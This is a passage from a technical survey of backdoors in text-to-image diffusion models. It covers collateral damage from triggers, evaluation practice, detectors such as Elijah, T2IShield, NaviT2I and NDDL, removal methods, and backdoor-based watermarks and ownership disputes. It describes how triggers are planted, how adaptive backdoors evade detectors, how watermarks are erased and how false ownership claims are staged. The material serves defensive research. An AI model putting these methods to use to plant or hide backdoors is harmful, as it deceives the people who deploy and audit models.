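Chen and Zhu built 120 prompts related to the black-and-white target by combining 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a robot, with six phrases such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". Another 120 prompts combined the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. Average drift was 9.4 times as large for the related prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that makes pictures blurry and 1.5 for one that produces dogs.

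A ratio can be large even when both drifts are tiny, so Chen and Zhu also checked the pictures. They generated one picture with each encoder from the same random seed, and used a clean CLIP model to measure how well each matched the prompt:

Δs(x) = s(x, I_b) − s(x, I_c)

Here I_b and I_c are the pictures from the backdoored and clean models, and s is CLIP similarity. For the worst-affected black-and-white prompts, similarity fell by 0.10, or about a third. Welch's t-test comparing related prompts with neutral ones gave t = −3.61 (p < 0.001). The t value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error.

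For the dog backdoor, the test found no difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that some dog prompts were still badly affected, because the worst 5% of related prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 for unrelated ones. This is weak evidence, because 5% of 120 prompts is six prompts, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

Such damage hardly affects the average over a general test set. If one caption in 200 specifies a black and white photo and the CLIP score for each of those captions falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.0005. FID is similarly insensitive to the damage.

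They explain the drift by the two losses used in training. One pulls triggered prompts towards the target, and the other holds ordinary prompts in place. The target's own vector moves little, but the space around it has to stretch to make room for the triggered prompts. For a prompt that differs from the target x_0 by a small step δ,

Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J · δ

where Δf = f_b − f_c, and J is the matrix of its derivatives at x_0. If J is large in some direction, prompts that differ from the target in that direction move a long way. Chen and Zhu estimated this stretching by comparing how much Δf changed between neighbouring prompts with how far apart the clean encoder placed them. It was greater around the black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones, and concentrated in a few directions. They suggest that styles suffer more than objects because many prompts share the same direction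 for a style.

The experiments don't rule out that any fine-tuning may damage black-and-white prompts more than others. For comparison, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned an encoder without a backdoor, but they tested it on general prompts. Testing the encoder that has the blur backdoor on black-and-white prompts would help settle this.

The damage also depends on the method. With a textual inversion backdoor, which does not modify the encoder's weights, CLIP similarity barely changed on most prompts, but poisoning with Nightshade lowered it on prompts near the poisoned concept. Chen and Zhu did not study backdoors in the denoiser.

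### What a sound report would contain

Researchers should generate several pictures per prompt and report how many prompts they used. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to over 99%. They should also repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds. When Chen and colleagues did this with six seeds for SemBD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate stayed between 99.8% and 100%, but the share of triggered prompts that one detector caught ranged from 12% to 36%.

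The triggered prompts should resemble what people type. Pan and colleagues tested their patch attack with prompts like "A photo of a garbage truck" and found almost no loss of quality. When Lin and colleagues used longer descriptions, the attack succeeded 34.1% of the time and the model's FID was 105.2, so anyone who tried the model would have noticed a problem.

A report also needs two kinds of prompts without the complete trigger. The first kind is close to the trigger and tests whether the backdoor activates by accident. SemBD's trigger was a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and Chen and colleagues found that 6% to 8% of prompts like "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" also activated the backdoor. The second kind is close to the target and tests whether the model can still produce that style or object on request. Chen and Zhu needed only 240 prompts to find damage that general captions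 would not reveal.

Evaluations should report content preservation alongside the success rate, preferably with a separate score for the images in which the backdoor worked. It would be even better to report the share of images that both show the target and preserve everything else, because two separate averages don't show how often both happen in the same image.

Finally, a report should name the judge and give its error rates, measured on a sample that people have labelled. It should report missed targets and false alarms separately, because misses lower the measured success rate and false alarms raise it. Running the judge on a clean model's images from the same triggered prompts is an easy way to estimate false alarms. The check has to cover each target separately. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's labels matched people's less often for top hats than for skin colour. Chen and colleagues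 used specially trained classifiers to judge objects and styles, but a general question-answering model to judge actions. Some of the gap between their success rates of 99% for objects and 77% for actions could therefore come from the judges.

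## Finding and removing a backdoor

Someone who has downloaded an image generator can test it for a backdoor before using it, or screen each prompt as it arrives. Testing the model is harder because the tester has to find the trigger without an example of it. Screening only has to recognise a trigger when somebody supplies it, but it cannot detect the backdoor before then. Removing a backdoor usually requires the trigger or at least one prompt that contains it.

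### Noise that is no longer ordinary

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, screen the starting noise. They sort its values into a histogram with 50 bins and compute the KL divergence from a histogram of ordinary noise. This measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, compared with the standard one, it equals

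KL = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

TrojDiff's blended trigger reduces the standard deviation of the random part to 0.6. If the mean were 0, that change alone would give a KL divergence from standard normal noise of 0.51 + 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.19. On CIFAR-10, Sui and colleagues measured 0.183 for noise containing the Hello Kitty trigger and 0.269 for noise containing BadDiffusion's eyeglasses. Ordinary noise averaged 0.031, because two random samples never match exactly. They set the threshold three standard deviations above that average, at 0.067, and detected every triggered sample. But when they designed a trigger to evade this test, 99.9% of the triggered samples passed.

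The test matters mainly to a service that lets customers supply their own noise, and such a service could instead stop accepting it. Clipping the image estimate at every step requires no detector, but whether it works depends on the sampler.

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, judge the whole model by reconstructing the trigger. At the noisiest step, a denoiser with a BadDiffusion backdoor receives ε + r and outputs about ε + 0.5 · r. Averaging over many noise samples removes ε and leaves 0.5 · r. A clean denoiser treats almost everything at that step as noise, so its average output is about r. An and colleagues therefore search for a pattern τ that minimises

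‖average of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − 0.5 · τ‖

In the one-pixel example, where r was −0.5, the backdoored denoiser's average output is −0.25 and the clean one's is about −0.5.

The pattern τ = 0 also minimises this expression, even in a clean model, so finding a solution is not evidence of a backdoor. An and colleagues therefore add τ to fresh noise, generate a batch of images and measure the average distance between them. If τ is a real trigger for a fixed image, the images are nearly identical. They also measure how noisy the images look, because a clean model usually produces poor images from shifted noise. They set the thresholds using clean models, or train a classifier on clean models and models backdoored by a different attack.

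They tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks and 13 samplers, and report close to 100% accuracy. The method probably works less well when the target is a class, such as horses in TrojDiff, because the triggered images then differ from each other.

*TERD* (2024) also reconstructs the trigger, in two stages. It first compares the denoiser's outputs for two noise samples that contain the same candidate trigger. It then generates a picture from the candidate and refines the candidate by treating that picture as the attacker's target. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD work well for simple triggers and high poison rates, but often fail when the trigger is complex or the poison rate is low. Their method, PureDiffusion, searches for a pattern that fits many denoising steps instead of only the first, and they report nearly perfect detection.

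### Attention maps that look alike

A text trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, so *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) examines cross-attention instead. Each token has an attention map that shows how strongly it influences each part of the picture. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" have very different maps. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger can make the other tokens' maps resemble its own, an effect they call assimilation.

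Their simpler test averages each token's map over all denoising steps and measures how far the L maps lie from their mean:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

Suppose a picture has two regions and a prompt has two tokens. If the maps are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their mean is (0.5, 0.5) and F is 0.57. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), F falls to 0.07. Wang and colleagues flag real prompts with F below 2.5. Their second test uses the covariance between maps, with a classifier trained on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts.

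Against the text encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues, the simpler test caught 97.8% of triggered prompts, and 92.5% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger. Against VillanDiffusion, it caught 95.8%, but only 66.1% of the flagged prompts contained a trigger. The covariance test raised that share to 80.2%.

Assimilation occurs when the trigger has to override the whole prompt. A backdoor that always produces the same picture has to stop "beach" from producing a beach, so the words' attention maps no longer cover separate regions. EvilEdit only replaces the keys and values of "beautiful cat" with those of "zebra". In a prompt about a beautiful cat on a beach, "beach" still controls the beach, and the trigger's map covers the zebra, much as the map for "zebra" would in a clean model. The maps remain distinct, so the test misses the backdoor.

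*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, by Zhai, Li and colleagues, measured the difference using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The covariance test scored 0.94 when the backdoor replaced the whole prompt, 0.62 for BadT2I's patch with a one-token trigger, and 0.58 for EvilEdit.

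UFID has the same weakness, although it examines only the finished pictures. It generates pictures from altered versions of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. It detected VillanDiffusion well, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but its AUROC for EvilEdit was only 0.43.

### One word with too much influence

Zhai had earlier led the work on BadT2I, one of the attacks that T2IShield misses. The method that Zhai and colleagues propose, NaviT2I, looks for a single word with an unusually large effect on the denoiser. It replaces each word in turn with padding, leaving out common words such as "the", and runs only the first denoising step. For word k, it computes

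V_k = (change in the denoiser's activations) / (change in the text encoder's output)

The division matters because removing an important ordinary word also changes the activations a lot. A trigger should stand out because its effect on the denoiser is large relative to its effect on the text vectors. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the values left after excluding the top quarter. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the score is 4.0. Zhai and colleagues flag a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

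NaviT2I's average AUROC over eight attacks was 0.96, compared with 0.78 for T2IShield's covariance test. EvilEdit was still the hardest to detect, at 0.86. T2IShield cannot handle Stable Diffusion 3.5 because that model has no separate cross-attention maps. On the same model, NaviT2I reached nearly 1.00 for a backdoor that replaces the whole prompt and 0.83 for one that changes an attribute.

NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt and T2IShield 7.4, but T2IShield spends most of that time generating the picture, which a service has to do for ordinary prompts anyway. Wang and colleagues put the analysis itself at about 10 milliseconds. If nearly all prompts are clean, NaviT2I therefore adds more work than T2IShield.

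The method also depends on the trigger being concentrated in a few words and acting early. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, discussed below, tested it on IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, and found an AUROC of only 0.55. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests on a DreamBooth backdoor, the AUROC was only 0.66 because the disturbance was small in the first steps and grew later.

### Denoising that leaves its usual path

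Backdoor Sentinel therefore follows the denoiser over time. For each step, it computes the mean squared difference between neighbouring noise estimates:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

This value stays stable for ordinary prompts but spikes when a prompt contains the trigger, at the steps where the backdoor pulls the picture towards the target. An auditor records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step t for 500 ordinary prompts, then flags a new prompt if its value at any step exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t.

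Choosing k_t is hard because the test makes many comparisons. If the values were Gaussian and independent, a threshold of three standard deviations over 30 steps would flag about 4% of ordinary prompts. Backdoor Sentinel varies k_t between 2.5 and 6, with stricter thresholds at the steps where ordinary prompts differ most. The auditor needs only a log of the noise estimates, so a company can keep its weights secret. But the company has to record the 500 ordinary prompts with the same guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, because a mismatch greatly reduces accuracy.

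Average accuracy over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. On SDXL, the average over four attacks fell to 78.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, tests covered only two versions of BadT2I. Accuracy was 77% and 85%, while NaviT2I did no better than guessing.

In *STEDiff*, Pan and colleagues describe a detector that combines differences between time steps with the unusual concentration of weight changes that backdoor training leaves behind. They report a detection rate of 99.8% in the best case.

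Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the denoiser deliberately. Their method, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a number λ before the softmax:

response = softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0. The first normally gets 73% of the attention. With λ = 0.2 it gets 55%, and with λ = 7 it gets 99.9%. SET tries five values of λ during the first five denoising steps and records how much the cross-attention output changes. A small network learns which changes are normal from 1,000 ordinary prompts, and SET flags prompts whose changes fall too far outside this range.

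SET's AUROC averaged 0.95 over five attacks and was 0.93 even on IBA, but its accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%. SET usually ranks triggered prompts as more suspicious than ordinary ones, but the cutoff it learns from ordinary prompts is wrong for this attack. An operator can't correct the cutoff without examples of the attack.

The newest method also learns only from ordinary prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarise each denoising step as a vector r_t that describes the attention, the latent and the predicted noise. A network G learns to predict how this vector will change, and the error at each step is

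E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_{t+1} − r_t − G(r_t, t)‖²

where d is the length of the vector. The method, NDDL, averages the error over short windows, so that a brief disturbance is not lost in the average for the whole process, and takes the worst window as the prompt's score. All three kinds of information were necessary. In a test with BadT2I, accuracy was 99% with all three and no higher than 64% with any one alone.

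NDDL's accuracy was at least 96.8% against each of five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was 91.2% against the text encoder attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I. In the same tests, STEDiff's detector was between 89.3% and 99.3% accurate, and did worst on the attack that Pan and colleagues designed themselves.

### The same detectors get very different scores

EvilEdit shows how far these results depend on who ran the test. The table gives detection accuracy, where guessing would be right about half of the time:

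| Test reported in | T2IShield, better version | NaviT2I | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I paper | 50.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% (NaviT2I) |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 51.0% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| SET paper | 49.7% | 61.2% | 65.1% |
| NDDL paper | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

In three of the tests, T2IShield was useless against EvilEdit, as the explanation based on attention maps predicts. In the fourth, it caught most cases. The difference in prompts is a likelier reason than the difference in model version. The first three tests used captions from MS-COCO, and the fourth used prompts from DiffusionDB, which were written by Stable Diffusion users. If the ordinary prompts rarely mention cats and the triggered ones always do, a detector may be partly recognising cats. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by using captions that all mentioned the trigger's object and adding the trigger to half of them. The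 fourth test also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, but that can't be the main reason, because Backdoor Sentinel also tried NaviT2I on version 1.5 and got 66.1%.

NDDL may still be the best of these detectors, since it beat the others under the same conditions. But its 98.5% can't be compared with Backdoor Sentinel's 74.4%.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose a service receives a million clean prompts a day and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will wrongly flag 10,000 of those prompts. If another 100 prompts contain a trigger and the detector catches 95, fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts will be a real attack. In the tests described above, about half of the prompts contained a trigger, so nearly all the prompts flagged by the same detector would have been real attacks.

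Several of these detectors have a false-alarm rate well above 1%. If the scores of ordinary prompts follow a Gaussian distribution, NaviT2I's threshold of 1.2 standard deviations flags 11.5% of them, or 115,000 out of a million a day. If the VillanDiffusion test contained equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, T2IShield's simpler detector must have flagged about half of the ordinary ones. A stricter threshold would flag fewer ordinary prompts but miss more triggers. AUROC doesn't show how many more, because it averages over all possible thresholds.

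A second check on the flagged prompts would help. Wang and colleagues cut a suspicious prompt in half, generate a picture from each half and keep the half whose picture still resembles the original picture. They repeat this until one token remains, or dismiss the alarm if neither half produces a similar picture. A 16-token prompt needs at most eight extra pictures, so checking 10,000 such prompts would take up to 80,000, a manageable increase for a service that already makes a million. The search had an F1 score of 86.4%, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms. It would probably fail for a trigger made of two separate words, such as "doctor" and "reading", if the cut falls between them.

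These error rates may not hold, because an attacker can design a backdoor to evade a particular detector. Such an attack lowered Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy, though it also made the model's pictures noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I stayed effective against the adaptive attacks they tried, but other attacks may defeat it.

### Removing the backdoor

The simplest remedy is to replace or remove the affected part, for example by restoring the official text encoder or deleting a suspicious LoRA file. Repairing a backdoored model makes sense mainly for a company that has fine-tuned it on its own data and doesn't want to lose that work. An and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning is not enough to remove the backdoor, and earlier tests of BadT2I showed the same.

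To remove a backdoor whose trigger is in the noise, An and colleagues use the pattern τ that their detector reconstructed. They train the model to give the same output for ε + τ as for ε. A frozen copy of the model provides the reference output, so that the model's ordinary behaviour does not drift towards the backdoor. This training almost eliminated the backdoor's effect. It needs clean pictures, but the model can generate them itself.

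For text triggers, Wang and colleagues locate the trigger and then edit the model so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Editing with a method called ReFACT reduced the average success rate of 16 backdoors from 97% to 1%.

*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) also requires knowing the trigger phrase in advance. The method generates pictures with and without the trigger and subtracts their average latents to find what the trigger adds. In a new picture, it finds regions that resemble this difference and blends in latents from the clean version. This removed BadT2I's patch from all of more than 100 test pictures, compared with 20% for an existing method for erasing concepts. It only partly removed a black-and-white style, because a style covers the whole picture rather than a particular region.

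This method seems to have little practical value. The blending formula repairs a picture's latents, not the model's weights, although the title calls it unlearning. The formula also uses a clean version of the picture, which anyone who knows the trigger could get by deleting the trigger from the prompt.

Backdoor Sentinel's removal method needs one prompt that the detector has flagged, but it works without identifying which words are the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of that prompt, keeping the original wording so that the trigger remains. A reference model and the backdoored model each generate pictures from these versions. The method then trains the backdoored model to denoise the reference pictures correctly when given the triggered prompts, and pushes its noise estimates for the two sets of pictures apart. This training covers only the part of the denoising process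 where the detector found anomalies, and takes about three minutes on one GPU.

| Backdoor | Success before repair | ReFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% |
| Average FID on ordinary prompts | 42.9 | 43.0 | 90.2 | 42.4 |

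ReFACT works when the trigger is a single meaningless character but not for most longer triggers, so T2IShield's 1% result looks less general. UCE, another editing method, removes more backdoors but badly damages the model. Backdoor Sentinel does best overall, but the test favoured it because the reference model was a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model the attacks had modified. An owner with an equally good clean model could often use that instead of repairing the backdoored one.

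UCE's result for EvilEdit also shows why a low attack success rate is not enough to establish that a model has been repaired. The backdoor made the model generate a zebra for "beautiful dog", and UCE then removed the phrase's meaning. The model stopped generating zebras for the phrase but still did not generate dogs.

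## Backdoors used as watermarks and proofs of ownership

Some owners plant a backdoor in their own model to recognise stolen copies. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give a particular response to a secret trigger. If another company later offers a generator that looks like a copy, the owner enters the trigger and checks whether the planted response appears. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) set out this idea for neural network classifiers. It also suits generators, because companies that run them online usually let customers see the pictures but not the weights.

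Other watermarks appear in every picture a model makes, usually as a string of bits too faint to see but readable with a matching decoder. They need no trigger, so they fail condition (b) and are not backdoors. They let the owner trace a single picture found online, which a trigger-based mark does not. In *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained models on pictures containing a hidden 64-bit string, and the pictures those models generated also contained it, with 99.9% of the bits correct. Someone who stole a marked model's abilities by training a new model on its outputs would therefore probably copy the mark by accident. A secret trigger would not carry over, since it never appears in ordinary prompts.

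### Secret prompts, words and processes

For text-to-image models, Zhao and colleagues planted a single pair: the prompt "[V]" and a chosen picture, such as a QR code. This is close to running DreamBooth on one picture, and it took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Training on that pair alone soon ruined Stable Diffusion's pictures of everything else, so they added a penalty for moving the weights θ away from their original values θ₀:

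L = E ‖x_θ(x_t, c) − x‖² + λ · |θ − θ₀|

Here x is the watermark picture, c is the trigger prompt, and x_θ(x_t, c) is the model's estimate of the picture from its noisy version x_t. With λ = 0, ordinary pictures lost their detail, and with a large λ the code no longer scanned. A value of 0.001 avoided both problems, though Zhao and colleagues support this with example pictures rather than success rates.

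Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Diffusion Model*, put a meaningless word, "ikun", into ordinary captions. In one version the word triggers the watermark image from anywhere in the prompt, and in the other it must come directly after the second word. The fixed-position version needed extra training examples that paired a misplaced "ikun" with a normal image, much as BadT2I needed examples with incomplete triggers. The average pixel error between the generated images and the watermark was 0.118 and 0.121 for the two versions, compared with 0.208 and 0.236 for clean models. That gap is narrow for identifying a stolen model, and the averages don't show how often a clean model's image comes as close to the watermark as a marked model's.

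Models that take no prompt need another place for the trigger. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, trained the denoiser on a second diffusion process, in which they mixed a trigger image b into every noisy picture:

x̃_t = γ · x_t + (1 − γ) · b

To extract the mark, the owner starts with ordinary noise. At each step, the owner feeds the denoiser the mixture x̃_t and uses the resulting noise estimate to take a normal step from x_t. On CIFAR-10, this recovered the watermark picture almost perfectly, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.998, compared with 0.029 for an unmarked model. Normal sampling never adds b, so customers never see the mark. But the owner needs the suspect model's weights to run this procedure, and a company accused of theft is unlikely to hand them over voluntarily.

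*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) hides a message in the generated picture instead of replacing it. When a prompt begins with a rare string of symbols, the watermarked Stable Diffusion model draws what the rest of the prompt describes and adds a faint pattern that encodes a 48-bit message. During training, a frozen copy of the model estimates the finished latent as ẑ, and the model being trained learns to produce ẑ + δ for a triggered prompt and ẑ for an ordinary one, where δ is the pattern that encodes the message. The model adds the pattern mainly in the last quarter of denoising, late enough that it doesn't change what the picture shows.

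The decoder read 99.2% of the bits correctly. FID was 16.7, compared with 16.2 for the clean model and 19.1 for a model with Zhao and colleagues' watermark. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes a newer variant in which the prompt also specifies the message to hide.

### Marks in a dataset

The owner of a picture collection can use a trigger to find out whether someone trained a model on the collection. In *DIAGNOSIS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) warped some of the pictures very slightly and added "tq" to the start of their captions. A model trained on these pictures learns to warp the pictures it generates when a prompt begins with "tq". The owner generates pictures from 50 such prompts, runs a classifier trained to detect the warping, and counts how many pictures it flags as warped. In another version, the captions are unchanged and the model learns to warp every picture it generates.

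They tested nine combinations of model, dataset and version, with 20 marked and 20 unmarked models for each, and classified all 360 correctly. The marked models warped 91.2% of their pictures on average and the unmarked ones 5.1%, according to the classifier. The trigger matters most when the owner can mark only a few pictures, as this test on a Pokémon dataset shows:

| Share of training pictures marked | Warped pictures, with trigger | Warped pictures, no trigger |
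|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 100% | 38% |
| 100% | not tested | 96% |

The trigger is in the captions, so a developer who replaces the captions also removes the trigger. The version without a trigger still works with new captions but needs far more marked pictures. Nearly all of these tests involved fine-tuning on small datasets, so they don't show whether 2% would be enough in a large web crawl. A positive result also doesn't show that the developer lacked permission, or even that the developer got the pictures from their owner.

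### The argument for ownership

An owner who accuses someone of copying a model relies on four premises:

1. a model without the mark would almost never respond this way;
2. the owner fixed the trigger and the expected response before testing the suspect model;
3. nobody else could have planted the trigger in that model or found one there;
4. the mark survives whatever the thief does to the model.

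A positive test doesn't depend on premise 4, because a mark that appears has evidently survived. But if premise 4 is false, a negative test isn't evidence of innocence.

For premise 1, suppose the owner has 10 secret prompts, and an unmarked model matches each by chance 5% of the time, independently. The probability of five or more matches is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

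which is about 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. The figure of 5% is realistic for a mark that a classifier has to recognise, given the 5.1% that Wang and colleagues measured for unmarked models in *DIAGNOSIS*.

The assumption that the prompts match independently is harder to justify. If all ten contain the same odd word and an innocent model happens to react to it, they could all match, and the probability of a false accusation rises towards 5%. The owner should use unrelated triggers and try them on several independently trained models. Testing many suspect models also increases the risk of a false accusation. Even at 6 in 100,000 per model, an owner who tests 1,000 innocent models has a 6% chance of accusing at least one.

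A long hidden message gives much stronger evidence. If each of 48 bits read from an unmarked picture independently has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance that at least 41 are correct is about 3 in 10 million.

Peng and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻³²⁴, but these don't give the chance that an unmarked model would produce the extracted pictures. Their test compares the pictures with copies of the watermark with added noise, so the p-values measure how clearly the pictures outscore those copies. The similarity of 0.029 for an unmarked model is better evidence for premise 1.

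Premise 2 rules out searching for prompts that pass by chance. Without it, someone who tried 100,000 sets of ten prompts on an unmarked model should expect about six sets to pass, and could present one of them as a secret trigger.

### Who put the mark there first?

A successful test proves that a model contains a watermark, but a thief can add one too. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a second watermark can coexist with the first, so both parties can show a working trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) reports an objection that the original scheme assumed a model could hold only one backdoor. That assumption fails for image generators, since Hydra put hundreds into one model.

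The usual way to show that the owner chose the trigger before release is a dated commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner combines the trigger and the expected response with a random string, computes a cryptographic code from them and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the trigger. In a dispute, the owner discloses the trigger, the response and the random string, and anyone can check that they produce the published code. Changing the trigger afterwards would produce a different code. The owner can instead deposit the trigger and a copy of the model with a trusted registry, which records the date.

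*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), a paper on marks in datasets, warns that a forged mark makes the result legally ambiguous if the owner can't prove which mark came first. According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), timestamps resolve this, because a forger needs the finished model, which the owner has already registered by then. This works only if the owner registers the model before anyone can steal it.

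*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to settle competing ownership claims without dates. Each party must produce a working model that lacks the other's mark. The real owner has the version from before the theft, but every copy the thief has contains the owner's mark unless the thief has removed it.

Neither reply stops a dishonest accuser who registers a misleading trigger in advance, which is the main problem discussed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. For example, the accuser could register a prompt that has a Greek capital alpha in place of the "A", with "Greek architecture" as the expected response. Unmodified models such as DALL-E 2 can respond that way, so premise 1 would be false even though the registration is genuine. A judge could expose this trick by entering the prompt into unrelated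 models.

An accuser could also plant a registered trigger in someone else's model by poisoning its training data, much like the copyright owner who hides pieces of a picture in a company's dataset. Unrelated models would not respond to the trigger, so the accusation would look sound. Comparing the two models' weights would help, because a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original, while an independently trained model does not.

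### Fine-tuning and deliberate removal

A thief will often fine-tune a stolen model just to make it more useful. In *SleeperMark*, Wang and colleagues tested how well three marks survived this, using detection thresholds that allowed at most one false match per million pictures. AquaLoRA marks every picture, without a trigger.

| Further training | Zhao and colleagues' picture | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
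|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 200 steps | 68.4% | 0% | 99.7% |
| LoRA, 2,000 steps | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 21.0% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet, 500 steps | 6.7% | 0% | 97.9% |
| ControlNet, 20,000 steps | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |

Zhao and colleagues had described their mark as robust to DreamBooth. The remaining 21% might still be enough, because an owner can generate many pictures. If each picture has a 21% chance of showing the mark, an owner who generates 20 has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. But the 21% is an average over five fine-tuned models, and some of them may have lost the mark completely.

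Wang and colleagues suggest in the supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) that the model stores Zhao and colleagues' picture like any other personalised subject, so new subjects displace it. SleeperMark's trigger has the same effect whatever the prompt describes, which may help the trigger survive when the model learns new things. Xie, Min and colleagues give another explanation in *RoMa* (2025). They found that marked models tend to settle in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights greatly increases the error. Their method smooths the path between the marked model and another set of weights, and they report that marks then survive fine-tuning much better.

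Earlier designs did less well or were not tested in this way. Peng and colleagues' watermark survived storage at lower numerical precision and random changes to the weights, until those changes badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. But it disappeared when they retrained all the layers with 20% as much data as they had used to embed it. Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning and acknowledge that someone who knows about the watermark could erase the secret word with textual inversion.

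Deliberate removal is a harder test. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, searched for the weight change that would damage a mark most. SleeperMark began to fail when they shifted the weights by 0.0003 in that direction, compared with 0.009 in a random one. A thief would presumably need the trigger and the decoder to find the most damaging direction, so this test assumes a very well-informed opponent.

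Cert-LAS watermarks a generator without a secret trigger. The owner trains the generator so that its pictures for an ordinary prompt such as "cat" look normal to people but mislead a private classifier. Training adds random noise to the weights, with more noise in the layers that fine-tuning changes most, so that the mark doesn't depend on exact weight values. To check a suspect model, the verifier adds similar noise to its weights and counts how often the classifier gives the owner's chosen answer.

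Qi and colleagues prove that the test must succeed if the thief's changes, measured relative to the noise, stay within a certain radius, but their proof doesn't cover larger changes. In their experiments, detection stayed above 99% after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on each of four datasets, and above 96.5% under targeted changes that defeated the older marks entirely. This is the strongest evidence of survival for any of these marks, but the verifier needs the suspect model's weights. The method is also not a backdoor, because it has no separate trigger.

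### Watermark or attack?

SleeperMark and the marks by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues meet all four conditions for a backdoor, since the marked models still look nearly normal on ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues' mark fits condition (b) less neatly because, as with TrojDiff, the trigger works only with special sampling code. In *DIAGNOSIS*, the version with "tq" is a backdoor planted through the training data without the knowledge of the developer who trains the model.

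The owner of a watermarked model enters the trigger personally and uses the resulting picture as evidence, whereas an attacker usually needs to get the trigger into someone else's input and wants the picture to affect that person or others. The owner keeps the trigger secret for protection, as does the publisher who stops a file from showing the Eiffel Tower on fire. The owner can still tell users that the model contains a mark without revealing the trigger.

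Backdoor removal tools can't distinguish an owner's watermark from a malicious backdoor. A method that removed every backdoor would also remove every trigger-based watermark, so a customer who cleaned a downloaded model for safety would unintentionally destroy the owner's evidence. For this reason, Yang, Peng and Jia (2024), in *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, call backdoor-based watermarks fragile against existing defences and propose one without triggers. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses BadT2I, VillanDiffusion and the text encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues as owners' watermarks, and T2IShield as one of the tools for removing them. Conversely, a training method that helps a watermark survive removal could also help a malicious backdoor survive.

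A thief who screens prompts first sees the trigger when the owner tests the model, and an unusual trigger is easy to notice. Qi and colleagues scored prompts by how unexpected their strangest word was, and the triggers for SleeperMark and for Zhao and colleagues' mark both scored above 95%. A thief who suspected a test could refuse the prompt or answer it with a clean model. The owner therefore needs several triggers, preferably ones that look like ordinary prompts, and should assume that each can be used only once.
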